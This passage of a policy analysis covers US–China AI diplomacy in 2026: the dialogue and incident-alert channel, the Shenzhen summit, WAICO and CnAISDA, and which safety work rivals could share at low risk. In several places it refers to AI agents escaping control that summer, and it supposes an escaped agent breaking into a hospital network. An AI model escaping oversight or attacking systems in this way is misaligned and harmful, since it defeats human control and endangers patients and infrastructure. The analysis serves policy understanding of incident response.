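Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails around the time of the meeting. Two days before it, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the meeting, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump said at the meeting that AI concerned humanity's future and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published its own account by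 the next morning.

A day later, both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. The table compares their accounts of both, and of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
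| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| AI at the Shenzhen summit | Agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi's call to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence". The Chinese text, as quoted by ChinaTechNews, kept the old term. This difference in wording is smaller than it looks, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. It could still cause trouble if the two governments ever have to define which systems an agreement covers, because researchers use "superintelligence" for something far more capable than present models.

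The Chinese foreign ministry also announced that the US and Chinese militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum might do as much for AI safety as the new channel, since an officer who sees a drone behaving strangely will probably call the other side's military rather than its treasury.

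An alert channel needs someone to answer it and a rule about when to use it. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, published a possible agenda for the November talks. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* says that the governments should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also says that other countries should have a voice. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that the two sides had left specific problems for the next round because time was very short in September.

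Yuyuan Tantian also interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could act first while the federal government moved slowly. California cannot make treaties, but most of the leading American developers are based there. A 2025 state law already requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The negotiators could start from its definition of such an incident, although 15 days would be much too slow to report an escaped agent.

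On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The channel was still unfinished, since *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying the countries "are establishing" it. A week later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

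Accounts of what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not use that phrase, nor does it mention a round of the AI dialogue or the channel. It records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump also opposed global rules for AI in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position is compatible with accepting a small bilateral arrangement, but BigGo Finance's secondary report is weak evidence that he accepted one.

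The account of the agreement on military decisions comes from Bessent, who described it to CNBC the day after the summit, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would go further than the Biden–Xi understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But requiring human involvement is a weak standard, because an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from an AI-generated list is involved in each decision.

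There is no public confirmation that the November round took place. On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. The caption accompanies *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an essay proposing that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Washington could argue that the Shenzhen summit met its looser deadline of an exchange "by November". Officials may also have met quietly. As of early December, neither government had announced that the channel was working or had been used.

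### What rivals can share at low risk

Some officials fear that cooperating on safety would hand a rival useful technology. Bucknall and colleagues examined this worry in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They point out that researchers in rival countries already work together on AI, and that the danger depends on the research topic. They consider whether a joint project could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to do harm.

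Research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals. Verification research need not reveal how to train a better model. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a laboratory follows when it tests a model or reports an accident. Joint tests for dangerous abilities carry more risk, because someone could learn which steps matter in making a pathogen by reading a good set of test questions.

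By these criteria, most of the proposed November agenda looks fairly safe. The two governments could define a serious loss of control without revealing anything about their models. They could also compare how they test models before release, as Bessent proposed, if they left out the most sensitive questions.

Incident alerts are harder. Suppose an American agent escaped and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. A useful warning would include the time, the systems affected and how the hospital could recognize the agent. It could omit the model's weights and training methods, but it might have to describe the software flaw that the agent had used. Chinese intelligence could then exploit that flaw elsewhere before the software's maker repaired it. The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to send a short standard warning first and the technical details once a repair was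 available.

Bucknall and colleagues examine technical risks, so their work cannot show whether either government wants to cooperate. But the results weaken the argument that any cooperation on safety must help the other side catch up.

### Safety work inside WAICO

One purpose listed in WAICO's agreement is to address AI's risks jointly, but the organization has announced no safety tests, incident reports or standards. President Tokayev's call for common testing standards remains a proposal.

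*Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), an essay published on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog eight days after the signing, proposes giving WAICO much greater authority. It describes a treaty body that could harmonize safety standards and monitor members' compliance. The main model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes nuclear technology and inspects how states use it. Because states took years to negotiate that agency's statute, the essay recommends a general convention first and detailed protocols later, as members become willing to accept them. One protocol would set up a facility for evaluating frontier models, with its own voting rules. Standing committees of safety specialists would prepare the standards, and a council representing affected communities, developers and governments would advise.

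The essay treats WAICO's design as unsettled, but the agreement that 29 countries had just signed gives it none of these powers. Members would probably have to negotiate a new treaty to add them. The governments that joined to protect their sovereignty would then have to admit inspectors.

The essay's aviation example is more promising. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, a country that departs from an international aviation standard must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization of the difference. According to the essay, this rule, rather than sanctions, led to near-universal adoption of the standards. WAICO could ask members to publish how their safety tests differ from a common standard, and they would give up little sovereignty by doing so. Even a standard used only by Chinese developers would cover many of the open-weight models that other members run.

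In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event alongside the Paris summit, and described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study based on dozens of interviews, found that the association's main function was to represent China abroad and that it did not test models itself. Several of its member institutions did, although the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear.

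Singer and colleagues think that some of the association's leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably supports the association mostly to gain a place in international discussions. The association's Chinese name puts development before safety. Still, it gives foreign institutes a Chinese contact, and it showed that China would discuss frontier risks outside the UN. It has no known role in WAICO. If WAICO's Council set up a working group on safety, the association's members would be obvious candidates to supply the testers, and their participation would be early evidence that China meant WAICO to do more than spread Chinese technology.

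### What difference the coalitions made

The network of institutes began a year before Pax Silica, so the joint tests cannot be credited to that coalition. Seven of the network's ten founding members later joined Pax Silica, but they had already found a way to cooperate on safety without it.

The coalitions had little to do with the largest changes in which countries sign AI statements. The United States signed a safety declaration alongside China in 2023 and refused to sign a much milder statement in 2025. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO existed on either date, but the American government had changed in between. The new administration later voted against the UN panel and declined to back the scientific report.

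Competing for coalition members did not stop the rivals from reaching their September agreement. It may have helped that the Treasury and a Chinese vice premier handled the AI talks, while the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry ran most of the coalition diplomacy. The agents that escaped that summer are a likelier reason for the talks than anything either coalition did, because the escapes gave both governments a recent example of the kind of accident they feared.

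The rivalry may have helped a little, though so far it has produced mostly speeches. Roytburg observes that Xi's language about human control closely echoed what speakers had told the Security Council, and that it let Beijing present itself as the responsible power. A government that is recruiting members has a reason to sound careful, and others can hold it to its public promises.

The measures that strained the talks came from the wider contest over technology. The new American rule on AI chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations.

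The coalitions could do more harm to safety work in smaller countries. Singapore helped lead all three of the network's joint tests, and China has invited Singapore to join WAICO. If Singapore accepted, it could bring tested methods to an organization that has none. But joining a WAICO working group on testing could violate the State Department's condition that partners not engage substantively in rival initiatives. Washington could exempt safety work from that condition without giving up anything it wants from the coalition.
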